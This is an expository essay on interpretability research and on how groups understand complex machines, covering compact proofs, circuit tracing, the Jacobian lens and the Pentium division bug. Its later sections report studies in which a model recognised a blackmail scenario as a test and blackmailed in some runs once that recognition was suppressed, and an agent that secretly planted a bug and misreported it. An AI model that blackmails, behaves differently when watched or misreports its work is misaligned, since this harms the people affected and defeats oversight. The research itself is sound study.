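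Nanda and colleagues acknowledge that they had to do much of the analysis by hand, and that larger models use more and larger mechanisms for harder tasks. Modular addition also has a short mathematical theory that people already knew, so we could expect a short explanation of a network that does it well, but not of a network that recognises every kind of likeness between shapes.

### The price of a guarantee

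*Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (Gross, Agrawal and colleagues, 2024) measures how accurate an explanation is for its length. It uses 151 small networks trained to pick the largest of four numbers between 0 and 63. The networks have 8,320 weights each and are right 99.92% of the time on average.

The networks all work in much the same way. A component called attention gives each of the four numbers a weight, which is multiplied by about 3.4 for each increase of 1 in the number. If the largest number is 50 and the next is 47, then 50 gets about 41 times as much weight as 47. Another part of the network copies the number with the most weight into the answer. Copying is less reliable for numbers below about 7, but this matters only when all four numbers are that small.

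Gross and colleagues used this explanation to prove that a network's accuracy is at least a certain figure. Each proof combines a general argument with a long calculation on the network's weights. It assumes that any part of the network the explanation leaves out will behave in the worst possible way. A vague or mistaken explanation therefore leads to a weak guarantee, but not to a false one. They compared 102 strategies, including these four:

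| Strategy | What it uses | Arithmetic operations | Average guaranteed accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brute force | Nothing about the mechanism | 2⁴⁷ (about 140 trillion) | 99.92% |
| Cubic | The separate paths through the network | 2²⁵ (about 34 million) | 95.3% |
| Sub-cubic | The full explanation | 2²¹ (about 2 million) | 70.2% |
| Sub-cubic, without one refinement | The full explanation, used less carefully | 2²¹ (about 2 million) | 34.9% |

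The brute-force proof runs the network on all 64⁴ lists, or nearly 17 million. The cubic proof has far fewer lists to check, because if a network of this type is right on certain simpler versions of a list, with at most three different numbers, it must also be right on the original. A person doing one operation a second would need 4.5 million years for the brute-force proof, 13 months for the cubic one and 24 days for a sub-cubic one.

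The refinement that doubles the guarantee in the table adds up worst cases more carefully. Suppose a proof requires the lowest possible value of a sum of two terms. In case A, the first term is 0 and the second is 10 or 11. In case B, the first term is 10 and the second is 0 or 1. The sum is always at least 10, but adding the lowest value of each term separately gives 0 + 0 = 0.

The proof can instead start by moving the second term's average in each case, 10.5 in A and 0.5 in B, into the first term. The first term is then 10.5 in both cases and the rest of the second is at least −0.5, so the total is at least 10. This works because the second term depends mostly on which case we are in. Gross and colleagues knew where to use the trick because they had studied the mechanism.

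They also found that among proofs of the same length, the guarantee tends to be better for networks that fit the explanation more closely. This makes the proofs a test of understanding, because someone who is wrong about how a network works will find it hard to write a short proof that its accuracy is high.

The main obstacle was noise. The attention component multiplies four tables of numbers together, and each is close to a simple pattern but has small, irregular errors. These errors mostly cancel out, but a proof that doesn't account for why they cancel has to assume that they all add up, which makes its bound orders of magnitude too large. Similarly, a hundred errors of size 1 with random signs usually come to about 10, but without knowing the signs we can guarantee only that the total is at most 100.

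Gross and colleagues suspect that in many cases there is no short, understandable explanation of why such errors don't build up from layer to layer. This is the best evidence so far for von Neumann's suggestion, at least about part of what a network does. Lacking such an explanation is a problem for guarantees more than for ordinary understanding, because an engineer can observe that the errors are small without being able to prove that they always will be.

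*Evaluating Explanations* (2025) recommends compact proofs for judging the accuracy and simplicity of any explanation of a network's mechanism, and cites further work with the method by Wu and colleagues and by Jaburi and colleagues. On larger networks, researchers have mostly proved more modest results. In *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability*, Hadad, Katz and Bassan (2026) looked for *circuits* in image-recognition networks of kinds commonly used to test verification software. A circuit is a small part of a network that produces a given behaviour by itself when the rest is set to fixed values.

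The usual way to test a circuit is to compare it with the whole network on a sample of inputs. Hadad and colleagues instead use software to prove that the outputs of the circuit and the network stay close for every image in a continuous range around the samples. In their experiments, circuits found by sampling could stop matching the network after tiny changes to the image. The proof rules this out within the chosen range, but it doesn't explain what the circuit computes.

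### Finding the parts that matter

Even when a short explanation exists, it may be very hard to find. In *The Computational Complexity of Circuit Discovery for Inner Interpretability*, Adolfi, Vilas and Wareham (2025) studied the search for circuits in a basic type of neural network. In one version of the problem, the goal is to find a circuit within a given size limit that produces the same output as the whole network on one input. A network with only 100 units has 2¹⁰⁰ possible circuits, or about 10³⁰.

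Adolfi and colleagues proved that this problem is *NP-hard*. A fast method that solved every case would also give fast methods for thousands of other problems, and nobody has found a fast method for any of those. The problem is still hard for shallow networks. Many of the hard problems they studied don't have fast methods even for finding approximate answers. Finding a circuit that matches the network on all inputs is even harder.

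Finding a circuit with at least one unit that it needs in order to work is much easier. If we remove the network's units in a fixed order, at some point removing a unit must break it, because the whole network works and an empty one doesn't. By repeatedly halving the range, we can find such a unit among a thousand with about ten tests. But the circuit may still contain hundreds of useless units.

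Hadad and colleagues give a small example of how a more careful search can go wrong. The signals are zeros and ones, and the network combines six parts with *exclusive or*, an operation in which two equal signals cancel out. The first part passes on the input *x*₂, the second and third both pass on another input, *x*₁, and the last three cancel out among themselves, so the network's output is always *x*₂. A circuit of the first three parts gives the same output, and removing any one of them breaks it, so a search that tries removing one part at a time will stop there. But the second and third parts cancel each other, so they can be removed together, and the first part alone is enough.

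These results are about the difficulty of finding an explanation, which is separate from the difficulty of understanding it. If a machine spent a year searching and found a circuit of twenty units that reproduces a decision, we could confirm this by running the circuit once. An NP-hard problem can also have many easy cases. The proofs apply to methods that must work for every possible network, including ones designed to be difficult, whereas training produces a much more limited range of networks. People can also use an explanation that isn't the shortest, as long as it is short enough to understand.

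Adolfi and colleagues focus on the worst case because we know so little about which networks are easy, and they want to find out what can be done without extra assumptions. They also think the failures of existing methods suggest that real cases are hard. This is reasonable, but extra assumptions can make the problem much easier. Simas proves that checking whether a system can do without even one of its inputs is intractable in general, under the usual assumptions of complexity theory. But the digit-recognition program is a decision tree, which divides all possible images into boxes and gives one answer for each box. If two boxes with different answers overlap on every block except one, that block is necessary. With 200 boxes, we would have to compare at most 19,900 pairs instead of checking 4.3 billion images.

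Anyone could read the decision tree's structure, but Simas notes that discovering such structure takes additional work when nobody has supplied it. Nanda and colleagues had to discover their network's structure by hand, even though the network could only add.

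## What have researchers understood inside large AI models?

Nanda and colleagues could tell they had explained their adding network because they already knew how to add with angles. Nobody knows in advance how a language model works, so it is harder to tell a good explanation from one that only looks good. Researchers can test whether a method is reliable by trying it on a complicated machine that people already understand.

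### A microprocessor as a test case

Jonas and Kording (2017), in *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?*, tried the methods of neuroscience on the MOS 6502, the processor in the Apple I and the Commodore 64. Another team had taken the casing off a nearly identical chip, photographed the silicon, and worked out how its 3,510 transistors (electrical switches) connect. Their simulation could run old video games, and it recorded the state of every transistor and wire. Jonas and Kording used it to start up Donkey Kong, Space Invaders and Pitfall, and analysed the recordings as if they came from a brain.

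They knew what a satisfying answer would look like, because students of computing learn it. The chip fetches an instruction from memory and decodes it. If the instruction is to add two numbers, the chip sends them to an arithmetic unit. That unit contains adders made of logic gates, and each gate consists of a few transistors.

None of the methods came close to this description. Jonas and Kording removed transistors one at a time, much as neurologists study the effects of brain injuries. Removing any one of 1,565 transistors made no difference, and removing any one of 1,560 stopped all three games. Removing some of the others stopped only one game, such as Donkey Kong. No transistor in the chip is specialised for that game, though a careless researcher might conclude from this result that one is. Suppose that a damaged adder loses the carry from one bit position, so that 1 + 1 there comes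 out as 0. A game that adds two 1s in that position may crash, while other games will run normally.

The other methods also found real patterns that were easy to misread. The activity of some transistors closely followed the brightness of the last pixel drawn on the screen, although the five that Jonas and Kording present had no direct connection with brightness. Whole regions of the chip had rhythms like brain waves, which were by-products of the computation. A statistical test of how parts of the chip influence each other identified some connections correctly and missed others. A search for patterns shared by many transistors found the chip's clock and the signal that switches it between reading and writing memory, but these explain very little about how the chip runs a game.

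Jonas and Kording had a perfect wiring diagram of the chip, complete recordings and the freedom to do any experiment. Their result suggests that complete access to a machine is not enough to understand it, and that a part can be active at the right moment, or even necessary, without doing what it seems to do. People can still understand such a machine, since they understand this one. But people designed the chip in layers, and someone who knows what an adder is can look for one. Jonas and Kording warn that if the brain is not simple, guessing at models of it and testing them may never lead to the right one.

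Researchers who study trained networks have the same complete access. They also have no designer to ask.

### Tracing a sentence about Dallas

When a language model processes a text, each of its layers produces thousands of numbers for every token. Researchers can easily record these numbers, but individual artificial neurons, the obvious units to study, usually respond to several unrelated things. This is probably because the model has to represent more concepts than it has neurons.

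Suppose two neurons have to represent three concepts. Dogs switch on the first neuron, Paris switches on the second, and tax law switches on both. If both neurons are on, the text might be about tax law, or about dogs in Paris. The explanation with the fewest concepts is usually right, because most pairs of unrelated concepts rarely come up together.

Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, turned this idea into a method at Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. They trained a second network to reproduce the output of a model's neurons using a much larger set of units, called *features*. The training penalises both errors in the copy and having many features active at once, so only about a hundred are active at each token. Many features respond to something people can name. Researchers label a feature by reading the passages that activate it.

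Researchers then trace how the features affect one another on a particular text. Ameisen and colleagues add a correction for whatever the features get wrong, so that the copy gives exactly the same output as the original model. They also hold fixed the original model's attention, the mechanism that moves information between tokens. The effect of one feature on another is then its activity multiplied by the strength of their connection. For example, a feature with an activity of 2 and a connection strength of 0.5 contributes 1 to the other feature's input.

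The result is a diagram called an *attribution graph*, which can have millions of connections even for a short text. A program removes the least important parts, typically leaving a tenth of the features and other nodes, which still account for about 80% of the behaviour. Researchers then group similar features by hand.

The copy might reach the same answer as the original model through different internal steps, so researchers finish by testing the original. They strengthen or suppress a group of features in it and check whether the output changes as the graph predicts.

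*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) did this with Claude 3.5 Haiku, using 30 million features. Asked to complete a sentence about the capital of the state containing Dallas, the model answered "Austin". In the graph, features for Dallas activated features for Texas, which combined with features for capitals to activate features for saying "Austin". This suggests that the model did not only recall an answer memorised from a similar sentence, although a more direct shortcut also contributed.

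When Lindsey and colleagues suppressed the Dallas features, the Texas features also became weaker, and the model named other state capitals. They then suppressed the Texas features and activated features for California, which they had found with a similar sentence about Oakland. The model answered "Sacramento", the capital of California. This is much better evidence than removing a transistor and seeing a game crash, because many kinds of damage can make a machine fail but few would produce this particular answer.

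The method also showed that the model can prepare a rhyme before writing the line. Given a line of verse ending in "grab it", the model wrote a second line ending in "rabbit". Features for "rabbit" and "habit" were active at the line break, before it wrote the second line. Changing these features at the line break changed the last word, but changing them at other points had no effect. Lindsey and colleagues found features for planned words in about half of the poems they examined.

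They estimate that the method gives them satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they have tried. They say that even then they find only a small fraction of the model's mechanisms, and that the cases they published are the successes. Ameisen and colleagues measured how much the method misses in another way, using a smaller model with 18 layers. Without the corrections, their best copy predicted the same next token as the original on 50% of the test texts, which excluded the easiest ones.

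The graphs also leave out why attention moves information from one place to another. In one example, the smaller model correctly completed the acronym for the National Digital Analytics Group by adding DAG after the letter N. The word "National" hardly matters in the graph. Ameisen and colleagues suspect that the word mainly affects where attention is directed, which their method doesn't explain.

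### Words the model is ready to say

In *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, Gurnee and colleagues (July 2026) used a second method to find the parts of a model's internal activity that it could put into words if a user asked. They studied several Claude models, mainly Sonnet 4.5.

Their tool, the *Jacobian lens*, measures how a small change in the activity at one layer affects the score of every token the model might output, immediately or later in the text. They average this effect over a thousand texts. Suppose a change raises the score for "spider" by 0.3 in one text and 0.1 in another. The average is 0.2, so the change generally makes the model more likely to output "spider". If the change raises the score by 0.3 in one text and lowers it by 0.3 in another, the average is zero because the effect depends on the context.

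Let *h* be the list of numbers at some layer, *f* the list at the last layer, and J the average of the derivative ∂*f*/∂*h*. The lens multiplies *h* by J to estimate the last layer's numbers, then turns these into a score for each token the same way the model does. The output is a ranked list of words. When Claude Opus 4.5 worked out (4 + 17) × 2 + 7, the lens showed 21, then 42 and then 49 at successively later layers, although the model wrote only the answer.

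Gurnee and colleagues tested the lens by replacing one word's direction in the model's activity with another's. When they asked how many legs the animal that spins webs has, the model answered 8, and the lens showed "spider" at the middle layers. When they replaced "spider" with "ant", the model answered 6. On 50 questions of this type, swaps produced the answer that fit the new word in 54% of trials with Claude Haiku 4.5, and in 70% with Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5.

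A single swap can also change the answers to many different questions. Swapping "France" for "China" changed the model's answers about the country's capital, language and continent. But such swaps worked in only 76 of 192 trials with countries, months, animals and numbers, or 101 when the swap was twice as strong. They worked best for countries and worst for numbers.

The most informative experiment used passages in Spanish. The researchers swapped "Spanish" for "French" inside the model. When asked for a famous author in the language of the passage, the model then answered Victor Hugo instead of García Márquez. When asked to continue the passage, it still wrote fluent Spanish. The lens showed the word "Spanish" about equally often in both tasks, but the model's output depended on it in only one. Someone who had only watched the activity would have wrongly concluded that the model relied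 on the word in both, the same mistake as with the transistors that followed the brightness of the screen.

Gurnee and colleagues compare their findings to the *global workspace theory* of consciousness, which holds that the brain makes a small part of its activity available to many specialised systems at once. They take no position on whether the models have experiences.

About 25 of the lens's words are meaningfully active at a time. Together they account for at most 10% of the variance in the model's activity, a measure of how much the activity changes from case to case. The remaining variance, at least 90%, doesn't necessarily represent 90% of the computation, because activity can vary a lot without contributing to the computation.

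On some tasks, the model's answer depends mostly on the part of its representation that the lens can read. For 90 questions with an unstated middle step, such as the spider, the researchers split the model's representation of that step into the readable part and the rest. Swapping the readable part, which accounted for roughly 10–15% of the variance, changed the answer as expected in 61% of trials. Swapping the rest did so in 28% of trials, and in 6% when the researchers prevented that swap from affecting the readable part.

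When Gurnee and colleagues suppressed the lens's strongest words throughout the middle layers, the model did very badly on questions that required an intermediate step, but it could still judge whether a review was positive, find an answer in a passage and do well on multiple-choice tests. Researchers still mostly can't explain how it does these tasks.

### Using an explanation

In 2002 the biologist Yuri Lazebnik argued that people understand a system when they can fix it, a standard that Jonas and Kording discuss. Gurnee and colleagues tried a similar test, predicting that if a model's silent reasoning uses the same internal directions as its speech, training it to say different things should also change its silent reasoning.

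Researchers interrupted Claude Haiku 4.5 in the middle of tasks and asked it to reflect on what it was doing. They trained only its replies to these interruptions, teaching it to answer in line with ethical principles. They then tested it, without interruptions, on records of an AI agent that had failed to find a software bug and had secretly planted one instead. The model had to write a progress report. On a scale from 0 for a full confession to 1 for an outright lie, its average score fell from 0.25 to 0.07.

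When the researchers removed 176 of the lens's words related to ethics and reflection, the score went back up to 0.22. Removing them from the original model made no difference. In a second test of honesty, removing such words undid only part of the improvement. Even so, the explanation had correctly predicted a surprising result, which none of the analyses of the microprocessor had done.

The lens can also reveal what ordinary tests miss. In one staged scenario, Sonnet 4.5 had access to company emails showing that the executive about to shut the model down was having an affair. The model never attempted blackmail in 180 runs. But the lens showed words such as "fake" and "fictional" as the model processed the emails, and in 71% of runs the model wrote that the situation was a test.

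After Gurnee and colleagues suppressed these words and others like them, the model mentioned a test in only 3% of runs and attempted blackmail in 13 of 180. It refused in the rest, often on the grounds that blackmail is wrong. Its perfect record had therefore depended partly on the scenario looking like a test, which nobody could have learned from the record alone.

### Four grandmasters

These experiments are about what people can learn about a machine. People might also want to learn from one, especially if it is better than any human at something. In *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap* (2023), Schut, Tomašev and colleagues tried to teach four grandmasters chess ideas from AlphaZero, a program that plays far better than any person. AlphaZero learned chess by playing against itself, without studying human games. A later version of the paper appeared in *PNAS* in 2025.

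Schut and colleagues looked for directions in AlphaZero's internal activity that corresponded to a plan, meaning a sequence of moves with a purpose. They kept the directions that contained something present in AlphaZero's games but not in human ones. They also required each idea to be teachable, and tested this by checking whether another AI system played better after seeing examples of it. They then used positions that illustrated each idea as puzzles.

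One of the grandmasters had a rating between 2600 and 2700, and the other three had ratings between 2700 and 2800. They first tried to solve a set of puzzles without help. They then saw the same positions with AlphaZero's line of play, but no explanation in words. Finally, they tried to solve new puzzles based on the same ideas. An answer counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's move.

| Grandmaster | Puzzles in each test | Correct before | Correct after |
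|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 12 | 0% | 42% |
| 2 | 12 | 33% | 58% |
| 3 | 12 | 25% | 42% |
| 4 | 16 | 38% | 44% |

In one position, a grandmaster moved his bishop to a natural square. AlphaZero moved it two squares further along the same diagonal, where a black pawn could chase it away, and then brought it back to the square the grandmaster had chosen. The apparently wasted move draws the pawn forward, which weakens the defence of Black's king. In one continuation, White can then give up the queen and still stand better, but would be losing if the pawn hadn't moved. The grandmaster called the idea clever once he had seen it. He solved none of the four puzzles on this theme before the lesson and two out of four afterwards.

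The results are encouraging, but the study was small. The percentages correspond to 13 correct answers out of 52 before the lesson and 24 out of 52 after it, and the fourth player improved by one puzzle. If the lesson had no effect and each player was equally likely to do better or worse, all four would improve one time in 16.

The study describes no control group. Schut and colleagues acknowledge that the puzzles may have varied in difficulty, so the second set may have been easier. The players may also have just learned to expect strange moves. A stronger test would give half the players the two sets in the opposite order and have a comparison group study the same positions without AlphaZero's solutions.

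The result also doesn't show how much of AlphaZero's knowledge people could learn, because the researchers had selected ideas that looked teachable. Some of these lessons still failed. One grandmaster found AlphaZero's move in a puzzle before the lesson but missed a similar idea afterwards. Others often mentioned the right move in their notes and then chose a different one.

Schut and colleagues think human players rely on rules such as bringing the king to safety early, while AlphaZero is freer to ignore them. If so, the players' difficulty is closer to what McGinn calls bias than to a permanent limit on what they can understand. The players had learned to predict some of AlphaZero's moves and could see the point of them, but they had not learned how its network found them.

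### Can an explanation cover the whole model?

Sceptics can point out that the successes come from a small and favourable sample. The graphs work for a quarter of prompts, and each explains only one output on one text. An explanation of the whole model would have to cover texts that nobody has tried. Ameisen and colleagues also studied the connections between features that hold for every text, and used them to explain how the model adds small numbers. But these connections were often harder to interpret than the individual graphs, because unrelated features interfere with one another.

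There are also a great many connections between features. Thirty million features form about 450 trillion pairs, and checking one pair a second without a break would take a person 14 million years. Some of what remains unexplained may have no short explanation, as Gross and colleagues suspected of the small errors in their networks. The Jacobian lens can identify only concepts that correspond to a single token. For "prompt injection", a way of hiding instructions in a text to trick a model, it shows "prompt" and "injection" separately, and the reader has to put them together. An idea that no human language has a word for might not appear in any recognisable form.

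The researchers who use these methods accept most of this. Lindsey and colleagues compare their tools to a microscope, which has a limited view but can still prove that something exists. They also compare models to living things. Biologists don't have a complete account of a single human cell, yet they know enough to cure many diseases. Only a tiny fraction of the 450 trillion pairs matters for any one text. The tools are also improving. In the 18-layer model, the copy agreed with the original more often as the researchers increased its features from 300,000 to 10 million.

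That improvement supports both sides, because more features made the copy more accurate but also made the explanation longer, and nobody can read descriptions of ten million features. The reply is convincing for particular questions, such as how the model got from Dallas to Austin, but less so as a reason to expect that people will one day understand the whole mechanism.

Most of this evidence also comes from a company studying its own models. Outsiders can use the software in Anthropic's *Open-sourcing circuit tracing tools* (2025) to repeat the tracing on models whose weights are public. *J-Space*, an explainer on Hugging Face, reproduces a small example of the Jacobian lens on an open model.

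How much the gaps matter depends on what people want to know. A chess player can learn one good idea from AlphaZero and ignore the rest of the network, but someone who wants to be sure that a model isn't planning to deceive its users has to check every part of it where such a plan might be. Gurnee and colleagues say that monitoring with the lens is not enough for this. The lens shows almost nothing intelligible in the first third of the layers, and they don't know whether this is due to the model or a fault in the method. A model that had practised a harmful behaviour often enough might also carry it out automatically, without using the activity that the lens can read, as Sonnet 4.5 did when it continued a Spanish passage.

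## What can many people with tools understand that none of them can alone?

Nobody could check every part of a large AI model alone, but people seldom try to understand large machines alone. The 6502 processor, which Jonas and Kording analysed, had about 3,500 transistors, and its designers drew the layout by hand. Nvidia's Blackwell, an AI processor announced in 2024, has 208 billion, and looking at one a second would take about 6,600 years. Thousands of engineers use computers to design processors like this, though none of them could describe one in full.

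Many of these transistors belong to copies of the same circuit. A 100-megabyte memory on a chip typically has 800 million cells of six transistors each, so an engineer who understands one cell understands the design of 4.8 billion transistors. But a modern processor also contains many circuits that differ from one another, and engineers need another way to deal with those.

### From a spreadsheet to a transistor

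Engineers divide a processor into layers. Each layer has an *interface*, a short statement of what the people working on the layer above can rely on. *Intel's $475 million error* (2024) traces the division operation through the layers of Intel's 1993 Pentium processor, down to individual transistors under a microscope.

| Layer | What happens during a division | What people working one layer up rely on |
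|---|---|---|
| Physics | A voltage on one strip of silicon lets current flow through another | A switch that turns on and off |
| Transistor | Nine switches share a wire, and any that is on pulls the wire's voltage down | A wire that stays high only if all nine are off |
| Gate | The wire responds to one pattern of bits | A circuit that recognises the pattern |
| Block | 112 such rows form a lookup table, which the divider uses to choose each digit | A correct quotient |
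| Instruction set | The command FDIV divides one number by another | A command that means the same on every compatible chip |
| Software | A spreadsheet calculates the price per item | A correct price |

Someone who writes a spreadsheet program doesn't need to know that the chip contains a table, and the table's designer doesn't need to know which numbers people will divide. Engineers can also replace one layer without disturbing the others. Intel's previous processor, the 486, found one bit of the answer at a time. The Pentium found two at a time, which doubled the speed, and programs could still use the same command.

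Engineers now use a language that looks like computer code to describe what a block should do. One program converts the description into gates, another places the gates on the silicon, and others check the result. Simulators run the design before anyone manufactures it. A timing program calculates how long a signal takes to travel each path through the chip and lists the paths that are too slow. For example, if the chip's clock ticks four billion times a second, a signal has 250 picoseconds to arrive. Passing through twelve gates at 15 picoseconds each takes 180 picoseconds, which is fast enough, but passing through twenty takes 300, which is too slow.

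The tools also produce details that no engineer follows. The Pentium's division table had 2,048 entries, and Intel used a program called Espresso to fit them into 112 rows of logic. Finding the smallest arrangement is NP-hard, like the search for small circuits in a neural network, so Espresso uses rules of thumb to look for a good one. An engineer doesn't have to know why it produced a particular row, because a computer can check all 2,048 entries almost instantly.

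Most checks are harder than that. Siemens' *2026 Functional Verification Study* (2026), a survey of 604 people working on chip projects, found that roughly half of project time goes to verification, which means checking that a design does what it should. Even so, Harry Foster of Siemens reports that only 5% of those working on custom chips had a design that succeeded the first time it was manufactured, down from 14.4% in 2024. An article about the 2018 survey put the usual figure at about 30%, according to Siemens, though a change in survey recruitment makes comparisons across 2024 less certain. When a chip fails, the team corrects the faults and manufactures it again, usually more than once.

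Foster doesn't think the survey identifies a single cause. The number of transistors is probably not the whole explanation, because smaller designs were less likely to work first time in an earlier survey cited in Siemens' *Conclusion* (2017). Siemens' *Five Signals from the 2026 Functional Verification Study* suggests that the hardest failures increasingly come from the boundaries between parts. A chip can fail when its hardware, software and power control interact, even if every block passes its own checks. Thousands of people may therefore understand all the parts of a chip before any of them understands how the parts behave together.

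### Five missing entries

The Pentium's division fault shows how a mistake can get through all these layers. In ordinary long division, every digit has to be right. To divide 754 by 26, we find that 26 goes into 75 twice, with 23 left over, and into 234 nine times, so the answer is 29. The Pentium's method allows negative digits, so a later digit can correct a slightly wrong guess. If we guess 3 as the first digit, we get 75 − 78 = −3, and bringing down the 4 makes this −30 + 4 = −26. The next digit is −1, which leaves nothing over, so the answer is again 30 − 1 = 29.

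The chip did this in base 4, with digits from −2 to 2. At each step it looked up the first few bits of the remainder *p* and the divisor *d* in its table to find a digit *q*, then calculated a new remainder, 4(*p* − *qd*). Edelman (1997) explains in *The Mathematics of the Pentium Division Bug* that the remainder must never be larger than 8/3 of the divisor, because the current digit and all later ones can account for at most 2 + 2/4 + 2/16 + … = 8/3.

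When *p* is just below this limit, the correct digit is 2, and the new remainder is at most 4(8/3 − 2)*d*, which is again (8/3)*d*. But five entries that should have contained 2 contained 0. If the chip used one of them, the new remainder was about ten times *d*, far too large for later digits to correct. For example, 4,195,835 divided by 3,145,727 is about 1.33382, but the Pentium gave 1.33374.

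Pratt (2005), in *Anatomy of the Pentium Bug*, puts the Pentium's error rate at one in 9 billion random divisions at the usual precision, or one every 75 minutes of continuous dividing. Intel's own testers found the fault in May 1994, but the company considered it trivial. That October, Nicely, a mathematician studying prime numbers, noticed that his Pentium had got 1/824,633,702,441 wrong. Intel at first replaced chips only for customers who could show they needed the accuracy. By December, after weeks of ridicule, it had agreed to replace them all, at a cost of $475 million.

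Testing every pair of 64-bit numbers was impossible, because there are about 3.4 × 10³⁸ pairs and a billion tests a second would take some 10²² years. Random tests were unlikely to find the fault quickly. Edelman proves that the chip could reach a faulty entry only from the entry directly below it, and only under special conditions. He quotes Pratt's remark that if people believe a chip can't reach certain entries, they won't try to write a test for them. The faulty entries were next to a region of the table that the chip in fact never used, which Intel had filled with zeros.

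Edelman warns against concluding that the method is too complicated to test. A test program by William Kahan picks numbers near the boundaries between the table's regions, where mistakes are most likely. To design such a test, someone has to understand the mathematics of the table.

People still disagree about why the entries were missing. Intel said that a script had left out five of them when copying the table onto the chip. Janeba's *The Pentium Problem* reports a rival claim that somebody had wrongly proved that the chip would never use them. *Intel's $475 million error* uses the pattern of transistors in the silicon to conclude that a mathematical mistake in defining the table left out 16 entries, 11 of them harmlessly.

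### An aircraft and a theorem

Boeing's 777, which first flew in 1994, was the first airliner designed entirely with three-dimensional computer models. It has about three million parts from many companies. A shared model could show where one team's pipe ran through another team's bracket, so engineers could move it before anyone cut metal. They still tested the aircraft's strength. In 1995 they bent a test aircraft's wings until they broke, at 154% of the greatest load expected in service, when the rules required 150%. Few engineers, if any, understood the whole aircraft, but the laws of mechanics let them predict its strength quite closely.

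Mathematicians have divided up work in the same way. A group is a set of operations, such as the rotations of a square. Finite simple groups are the building blocks of all finite groups, much as prime numbers are of whole numbers. Every finite simple group belongs to one of 18 infinite families or is one of 26 exceptions. About a hundred mathematicians proved this classification theorem over several decades, in hundreds of articles that fill more than 10,000 pages. The statements of the theorems serve as the interfaces, so an author can use another's result without rereading its proof.

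Daniel Gorenstein, who had organised much of the work, announced in the early 1980s that the proof was complete, but the part about quasithin groups depended on a long manuscript that Geoffrey Mason had neither finished nor published. Mathematicians used the theorem for about twenty years before Michael Aschbacher and Stephen Smith filled the gap in 2004, with a proof of more than 1,200 pages.

The theorem turned out to be true, but a missing part can go unnoticed for longer in a proof than in an aircraft. A mathematician who relies on the statement of a result can't tell whether its proof is finished, at least without a machine to check every step. Other mathematicians have since been writing out a revised proof in a series of books, partly because the people who know the original are getting old. A group can lose understanding that its members once had, even if the written proof survives.

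### Does the group understand, or only succeed?

The philosopher John Hardwig argued in 1985 that much scientific knowledge depends on trust. One of his examples was a physics article in which 99 authors measured how long certain particles last. No author could have done all the work, and many could not have judged the parts done by others. Hardwig concluded that either people can know something without having the evidence for it, or some knowledge belongs to a group and to none of its members.

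One reply is that this trust doesn't have to be blind, because a physicist can compare several experts, look at their past results and ask another laboratory to repeat a measurement. These checks give good grounds for claiming to know that a result is right, but weaker grounds for claiming to understand it. Someone who reads in a newspaper that the Pentium had five bad table entries knows the cause of the errors but can't tell which divisions were safe. Someone who has followed Edelman's proof can tell, because it shows that only divisors with six ones in a row, in the fifth to tenth binary places, were at risk.

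Daniel Dennett used the term *distributed comprehension* for what many minds understand together. Boudry and colleagues agree, and say that probably no single scientist understands every detail of the discovery of the Higgs boson, but the scientific community does. Dennett thought people resist this idea because they admire the lone genius who has everything worked out.

The eight billion people who work through a language model with pencils are a problem for Dennett's view, because together they can produce its answer but can't explain it. The musician Brian Eno describes a milder case in an essay for Edge. He relies on heating oil, buses and supermarkets without knowing how they work, and says that what he calls understanding is really "managing my ignorance more effectively". That is a good description of life in a complicated society, but such a society could also contain parts that nobody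 can explain.

A better test is whether the group can explain a failure and predict what would happen if something were different. People passed this test with the Pentium. Tim Coe, an engineer who had designed similar circuits, reconstructed the chip's division method just by studying its wrong answers. Others worked out which numbers were at risk and how large the errors could be. Nobody needed to master both the mathematics of division and the physics of silicon, because each person understood one part and how it connected to the next. That seems enough to say that the group understood the divider, though its members still can't agree on why the entries were missing.

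Paul Humphreys raised a different difficulty, about computer simulations, when he called a process *epistemically opaque* to people who don't know all the steps that matter to its result. A simulation of a processor may take trillions of steps, so no person could go through them all, and dividing them among a thousand people would hardly help. In 2018 the philosophers Juan Durán and Nico Formanek replied that people can trust a simulation without going through its steps if they have good evidence that the method is reliable, for instance because its earlier results matched measurements.

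Their reply justifies using the answer but doesn't explain it. Besides trusting their simulator, chip designers can stop it at any tick of the clock, look at any wire and trace why it is on. The whole run is too long for anyone to follow, but people can examine and explain any step in it.

### What a trained network lacks

These successes depended on several conditions, and trained networks meet only some of them.

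The most obvious way for many people to understand a system together is to separate its parts. If 1,000 components can all affect one another, they form 499,500 pairs. If engineers put them into 20 blocks of 50 that interact only through interfaces, there are 24,500 pairs inside the blocks and 190 pairs of blocks, about a twentieth as many in total. Chip designers divide their work this way on purpose, but ordinary training doesn't require a model to have separate blocks. Researchers have still found partly separate pieces in language models, such as the representation of "spider", but other pieces interfere with one another.

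Chips also have stable interfaces. An engineer who learned what FDIV does on the 486 could use that knowledge on the Pentium. A language model's outer interface is stable, since it takes in text and produces text, but a direction that means "Texas" in one model isn't guaranteed to mean it in the next. Even small networks that learned modular addition differed in their mechanisms. A group that spends a year mapping one large model may have to redo much of the map when its successor appears. General methods and some findings will carry over, but colleagues studying the new model can't build on the rest.

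Engineers know the laws that govern a processor, from the behaviour of silicon to the rules of logic. In one way neural networks are better understood than a wing, because people know exactly what arithmetic a network does, whereas any calculation of a wing's strength is approximate. But people have no theory of the levels between that arithmetic and the network's answers. Logic explains how a processor's switches can divide numbers, but no comparable theory explains how a network's multiplications produce a good answer about the French Revolution.

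Networks' greatest advantage over chips is how quickly researchers can test them. Manufacturing a new version of a chip takes months, but a researcher can change one number in a network and rerun it in seconds. The difficulty is knowing what to test for. Division has a definition, so anyone can recognise a wrong quotient, but people disagree about whether an answer is misleading. A Pentium also divides the same way whether or not anyone is testing it, while the blackmail experiment with Claude Sonnet 4.5 suggests that a language model may behave differently when it is being tested. After investigating cybersecurity incidents involving its models, Anthropic wrote that its audits before release had not led it to expect such severe misalignment, meaning behaviour at odds with what the developers intended.

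A larger team will therefore learn more about a network than a small one, but adding people will probably help less than it does in chip design, because the team has to discover the network's parts before it can divide them among its members. This could change if researchers found reliable units and a theory of how they combine.

### When the tool is an AI

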